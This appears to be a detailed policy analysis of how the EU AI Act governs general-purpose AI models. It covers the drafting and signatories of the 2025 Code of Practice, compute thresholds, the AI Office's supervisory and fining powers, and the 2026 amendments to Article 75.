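The November draft would have given codes more force. The Commission could have approved a code through an implementing act, with a vote by national experts, and providers that followed it would have had a presumption of conformity. The negotiators kept the presumption for standards only. Companies lost some legal certainty, but the change was sensible because providers help shape the code that is supposed to constrain them, and a presumption would have made it harder for the Commission to act if the code turned out to be weak.

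The French, German and Italian governments had wanted a code to replace most legal duties on models. Under the Act, a provider can leave the code at any time but must still meet its legal duties.

Article 56 also allows the Commission to set common rules through an implementing act if a code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office judged it inadequate. This gave companies a reason to help produce a workable code, since they might like the Commission's rules less. The Commission could probably still use this power if it later found a code inadequate.

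National governments have less say over codes than the original Act gave them. Under the 2024 wording, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office and the AI Board assessed codes together. The Commission could also approve a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". It was unclear whether a code had any legal effect without that approval. A critic on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025) thought it had none, but the Commission decided that a positive assessment was enough.

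In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed the implementing act for approving codes of practice. The Commission now assesses codes itself, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. According to the recitals, formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity. The Council agreed to the change despite its earlier preference for implementing acts. National experts would still vote on any common rules.

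### The Code of July 2025

The Commission received the finished Code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). In January 2024, however, the Belgian Presidency had told ambassadors that industry would develop the codes with the participation of the member states.

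The governments had little influence on the drafting. The AI Board's steering group on general-purpose AI started work only after the experts had begun. According to the European Commission's minutes, several members at a Board meeting in spring 2025 asked for more consultation of the member states and longer consultation periods. The governments' formal role came on 1 August, when the Board adopted its own assessment that the Code was adequate, one day before the duties took effect.

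The Code has three chapters:

- **Transparency** provides a standard form for documenting a model. Signatories also commit to answering necessary questions from companies that build on it, normally within 14 days.
- **Copyright** covers respect for opt-outs, technical safeguards against output that infringes copyright, and a contact point for complaints.
- **Safety and Security** concerns only the systemic-risk tier and contains ten of the Code's twelve commitments.

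Signatories to the safety chapter must write a framework for managing risk and then give the AI Office a report on each model. They have to examine at least four dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each one they set measurable limits in advance, test the model and judge whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, they must add safeguards and assess the model again before releasing it.

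The chapter also revives part of the Presidency's October plan by normally requiring signatories to have independent outside evaluators test their models. Signatories can skip this if the model is about as safe as one that already complies, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The main difference is that companies choose the evaluators themselves, with no register of experts vetted by the AI Office.

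### Who signed

Kroet reported on 1 August 2025 that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI was listed separately because it had signed only the safety chapter. It has to show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

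Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, the two start-ups at the centre of the 2023 dispute, both signed the Code. This shows that they could accept the Code once the rules existed. It does not show that they had come to like the rules, because refusing to sign would have left them with the same duties and less certainty about how to meet them.

The list of signatories does not include Meta, the most prominent absentee, or the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. The signatories now have a task force, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. It first met on 30 January 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*).

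### Which models count

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model by the wide range of tasks it can perform, which leaves many borderline cases. The Commission added a rule of thumb in guidelines it published on 18 July 2025. A model normally counts if its training used more than 10^23 FLOPs and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This compute threshold is a hundredth of the one for the systemic-risk tier.

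Fairly small models exceed this figure. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOPs, by the standard approximation for training compute. But a model that only transcribes speech does not count as general-purpose, however much compute its training took, because its range of tasks is too narrow.

Under the guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model can also become a provider, but normally only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. For a model trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOPs, that means more than 3 × 10^23 FLOPs. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so most businesses that customise a model will not take on a provider's duties. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means.

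### Objections to the Code

Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The critic on Verfassungsblog had made a similar argument about the third draft, under which providers would have to prohibit users from infringing copyright. Neither the AI Act nor the EU's copyright directive contains that requirement. The critic did not necessarily think the requirement unreasonable, but objected to adding new obligations without a democratic procedure.

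Signing the Code is legally voluntary, but companies that follow it can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The United States government's accusation that the Commission forced American companies to sign goes too far, since Meta refused and kept the right to comply by other means. The complaint about copyright is stronger, because the final Code kept the commitment to prohibit infringing uses. A provider that rejects that commitment could leave out the copyright chapter, as xAI did.

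Companies also had little time to prepare. Andrews noted in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Code appeared three weeks before the duties took effect. The delay did less harm than it might have, because the Commission could not impose fines for another year.

Other critics thought the model providers had too much influence. The providers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings in which few could speak. Article 56 gives providers a larger role than civil society, and they know their technology best. But they had the most to gain from weak commitments, which is a good reason to give independent researchers similar access when the Code is next revised.

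The safety chapter also leaves providers considerable discretion. They decide how much risk is acceptable, and they have to publish summaries of their safety reports only in limited circumstances. The public therefore depends on the AI Office, which sees the reports even when the public does not, to notice when a company has set its risk limits too loosely. Defenders can fairly point out that companies must set these limits before testing, which makes it harder to move them when a release is due, and that full publication could reveal trade secrets or help attackers.

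## The AI Office, fines and the member states' share of supervision

The AI Office supervises companies that provide general-purpose AI models. National authorities supervise most AI systems, including most of the products that other companies build on those models. The Presidency proposed this division in autumn 2023, and the negotiators changed little of it. A 2026 amendment later moved some systems from national authorities to the Commission.

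### Why the Commission supervises models

The Act relies on market surveillance for AI systems, the method by which national authorities check products such as toys and lifts once they are on sale. In the Council of the EU's note of 17 October, the Presidency wanted to keep this method for AI systems, but argued that foundation models were so complex and capable that the EU should centralise its expertise on them.

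Central supervision also had a practical advantage, which the Presidency did not spell out. A few companies make the strongest models, and each sells the same model in all 27 countries. Under national supervision, 27 authorities would have competed for the same scarce specialists to examine the same models. The EU could have put the country where a company has its European headquarters in charge, as it does in data protection, but much of the work would then have fallen to Ireland.

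The Presidency wanted the Commission to host the Office to avoid the cost of a new body. It suggested paying for the extra staff with levies on very capable models and widely used systems. The November draft no longer mentioned a levy and the Act does not contain one, so the Office depends on the EU budget.

In October the Presidency also wanted the Office to supervise general-purpose AI systems with very many users. By November it had narrowed the Office's enforcement powers to models and left all systems to the national authorities.

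### Whose idea it was

The Presidency itself wanted central enforcement and did not treat it as a concession to the Parliament. The Parliament's June 2023 position had also included an AI Office, but as an independent body that would mainly coordinate national authorities. The Presidency kept the name and gave the Office direct powers over companies.

In the Council of the EU's note of 28 November, the Presidency told ambassadors that the new rules for models "would require" more centralised oversight. It added that the AI Office would become an international reference point, as the first body in the world able to enforce such rules. The Presidency also said it would have to consider concessions to the Parliament on secondary legislation, but it did not say this about the AI Office.

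Giving the Commission the new powers was a concession for some of the other governments, which were still asking for a smaller AI Office in January 2024. But the request had come from their own Presidency at least as much as from the Parliament. The notes do not show who had the idea first. It may have been the Commission, since its officials take part in trilogues and it stood to gain the powers.

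### From a request for information to a recall

An investigation can begin after a company that builds on a model complains about the model's provider, or after a national authority asks the Commission to act. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts whom the Commission selects, can also send the Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk tier. The Commission can also act on its own initiative.

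The AI Office usually starts by asking for information. Under Article 91 it can request the documentation the provider must keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. Before making a request, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which gives both sides a chance to settle the matter informally.

If the answers are not enough, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board. It can also evaluate a model in the systemic-risk tier to investigate the risk directly, particularly after an alert, and can appoint outside experts to do the work. In November the Presidency proposed access through an application programming interface, which lets software send a model inputs and receive its outputs, or through other remote tools. The published Act also mentions source code, which matters because testers who can only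 send inputs see how a model behaves but learn little about how the company built it.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that a provider meet its duties, reduce a systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. In October the Presidency had described suspending a model as "a last resort". The November draft allowed a withdrawal or recall only if an evaluation had raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The published Act applies that condition to risk-reduction measures but lists restriction, withdrawal and recall in a separate point without it. The Commission must still find a recall necessary and appropriate, and the provider can challenge it in court.

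A provider can avoid such an order by offering commitments to reduce a systemic risk. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the case.

A recall works much better on a model that runs on the company's own servers, because the company can switch it off. Nobody can retrieve the copies of an openly released model that users have already downloaded.

### The fines

The November draft left the maximum fine blank, as "[X]%" of a provider's worldwide turnover. Under Article 101 of the Act, the maximum is 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Belgian Presidency explained in the Council of the EU's note of 26 January 2024 that this matched the maximum for providers of high-risk AI systems.

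The two figures meet at a turnover of 500 million euros. Above that, the percentage sets the limit, so a company with a turnover of 100 billion euros could face a fine of up to 3 billion. Below it, the fixed sum applies, so a start-up with a turnover of 20 million euros could in theory owe three quarters of a year's revenue. As adopted in 2024, the Act caps fines for small firms at the lower of the two figures when they break its rules on AI systems, but not its rules on models. The Commission must keep every fine proportionate, however, which should protect small model providers in practice.

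The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, withholds information or gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model, or ignores a required measure. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. It must also consider the provider's commitments, including those in a code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

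Losing access to the EU market would probably cost the largest companies more than the maximum fine. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model may therefore deter them more than fines, although it would be politically harder to use.

### What the governments kept

The governments express their collective views through the AI Board. One of the national representatives chairs it, and the Commission attends without a vote. The Presidency kept this composition from the general approach and added tasks, including giving opinions on the scientific panel's alerts. The Commission must inform the Board before acting on an alert.

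These are rights to be heard, and the Board cannot block or order an investigation. The governments have more influence over procedure, because the Commission sets the detailed rules for evaluations and fines through implementing acts, on which national experts vote. They do not vote on the outcome of a case. The procedure for fines was one of the six provisions on which the Parliament had disputed the type of act, and the Council prevailed on it.

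The governments lost the smaller power of appointing the advisory forum, which brings together companies, civil society and academics. In November the Presidency wanted the Board to appoint it, but under the Act the Commission does.

Member states also kept the freedom to organise their own supervision. The Parliament had wanted a single supervisory authority in each country. Under the Act, a member state can divide the work among several market surveillance authorities, for instance by leaving banks to the financial regulator, as long as one of them serves as the single point of contact. National authorities can also call on the scientific panel's experts, which helps countries that cannot afford many of their own.

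### The end of the Council's rule on general-purpose AI systems

The Presidency's November draft kept a version of the Council's 2022 rule, which applied adapted high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI systems. The draft added a requirement that providers name the permitted high-risk uses in their instructions.

The draft was also stricter with providers whose instructions excluded high-risk uses than the 2022 text had been. In a footnote, the Presidency said a recital should state that these providers are expected to back up their instructions with "proper technical means" to prevent those uses, such as making a chatbot refuse certain prompts.

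In December the negotiators dropped the adapted requirements and kept only the lighter rules on sharing information and on cooperation between authorities. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information.

The change moved much of the burden to customers. Under Article 25, a company that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties for it. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants could therefore have to meet requirements that the Council had wanted to place on the chatbot's maker.

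There is a reasonable argument for this, since the employer chooses the purpose and can see how the tool affects applicants, while the maker of a chatbot can hardly prepare for every high-risk use. But the employer cannot retrain the model or correct its biases at the source. The new duties on models only partly replaced what the Council gave up, because they require providers to tell customers about a model's limits but not to make it suitable for high-risk work.

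### A year of duties without enforcement

Providers' duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to demand information, evaluate models, require measures and impose fines began only on 2 August 2026. Until then, the AI Office could ask companies to cooperate but could not compel them.

Models already on the market when the duties took effect have two more years to comply, until 2 August 2027. The Belgian Presidency said this applied whether or not the provider substantially modified the model in the meantime. The extra time probably matters little for the most advanced models, which companies replace quickly, but more for older models that remain in other companies' products.

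Under the Presidency's November draft, fines would have begun about a year after the Commission published the necessary implementing acts, so delays at the Commission could have postponed them indefinitely. The Act removed that risk by setting a fixed date.

The Commission sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, about three weeks after its powers began. The requests are the first step of the procedure and do not mean that the companies have broken the law. In September the Commission warned that it could recall models, which is its strongest power.

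The AI Office's capacity is more doubtful. Its evaluation unit reportedly has 36 people, roughly one for each model that Epoch AI had counted above the systemic-risk threshold. The companies they deal with know their own models far better and employ many more researchers. Outside experts can help, but the Office still needs enough staff to decide what to test and to judge the results.

In the 2026 negotiations, the Parliament wanted the amended law to guarantee the Office enough permanent expert staff, with the AI Board assessing its needs. In the final text, Council of the EU paper PE-CONS 30/1/26, the binding article provides only for "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget procedure. The text mentions permanent staff only in a recital and omits the Board's assessment. The European Parliament's summary of the reform says that the Commission "will allocate" adequate resources,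 but the law guarantees no particular budget or number of staff.

### The dispute over Article 75

Some companies make both an AI system and the model it runs on, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The 2024 version of Article 75 let the AI Office supervise such systems, but did not clearly exclude the national authorities.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to make the Office's competence exclusive as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which also postponed many rules for high-risk systems. The proposal also covered AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines, which the Commission already supervises under the Digital Services Act. This revived part of the Presidency's October 2023 plan, under which the Office would have supervised the most widely used systems.

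According to the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the Council accepted exclusive supervision by the AI Office and the Parliament opposed it. The Parliament wanted national authorities to be able to step in where the Office took no action. For a system on a large platform, the authority in the country of the provider's main establishment would have had this power.

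The Council, which represents the member states' governments, defended the Commission's monopoly, but it had also added exceptions in the areas where governments most wanted to keep control. The exceptions cover systems that police, border authorities and certain financial institutions provide, and systems for critical infrastructure and the courts. AI in products such as medical devices also stayed outside the Office's exclusive competence. With these areas protected, the governments had less reason to want 27 national authorities examining the same chatbot.

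The second trilogue failed on 28 April 2026, with Article 75 among five topics still open. Article 75 was probably not the main obstacle, because in a Council of the EU note two days later the Presidency asked ambassadors for more flexibility on only two of the five topics, the ban on sexual deepfakes and the treatment of AI in regulated products. Negotiators reached a deal in May, and the Parliament approved it on 16 June (Council of the EU, *Adoption of the legislative act*, 2026). The law entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), and the new powers over systems applied from 2 August (Digital Policy Alert).

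The final wording favours the Council. Under Article 75, the AI Office "shall be exclusively competent" for systems whose provider also makes the model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's maker. The Council's exceptions remain. National authorities still supervise a recruitment tool that an unrelated company builds on OpenAI's model, and an employer that only uses ChatGPT.

The Office also gained stronger powers over these systems than the 2024 Act gave the Commission over models. It can enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms during an inspection. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily turnover until the company cooperates. The law restricts the use of information from such an investigation to the purposes of the AI Act, which appears to let the Office use evidence about a chatbot in a case about the model behind it.

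The Parliament obtained a procedure for national authorities to ask the Office to act. An authority with well-founded reasons to suspect a breach can send a request, and the Office must take "utmost account" of it. Within four months, the Office must either say that it will use its powers or explain why it will not. The April compromise text had allowed such requests but set no deadline for a reply.

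The deadline makes it harder for the Office to ignore a complaint, but it does not solve the problem that worried the Parliament. If the Office lacks the staff to pursue a case, it can say so within four months, and the national authority still cannot open one itself.
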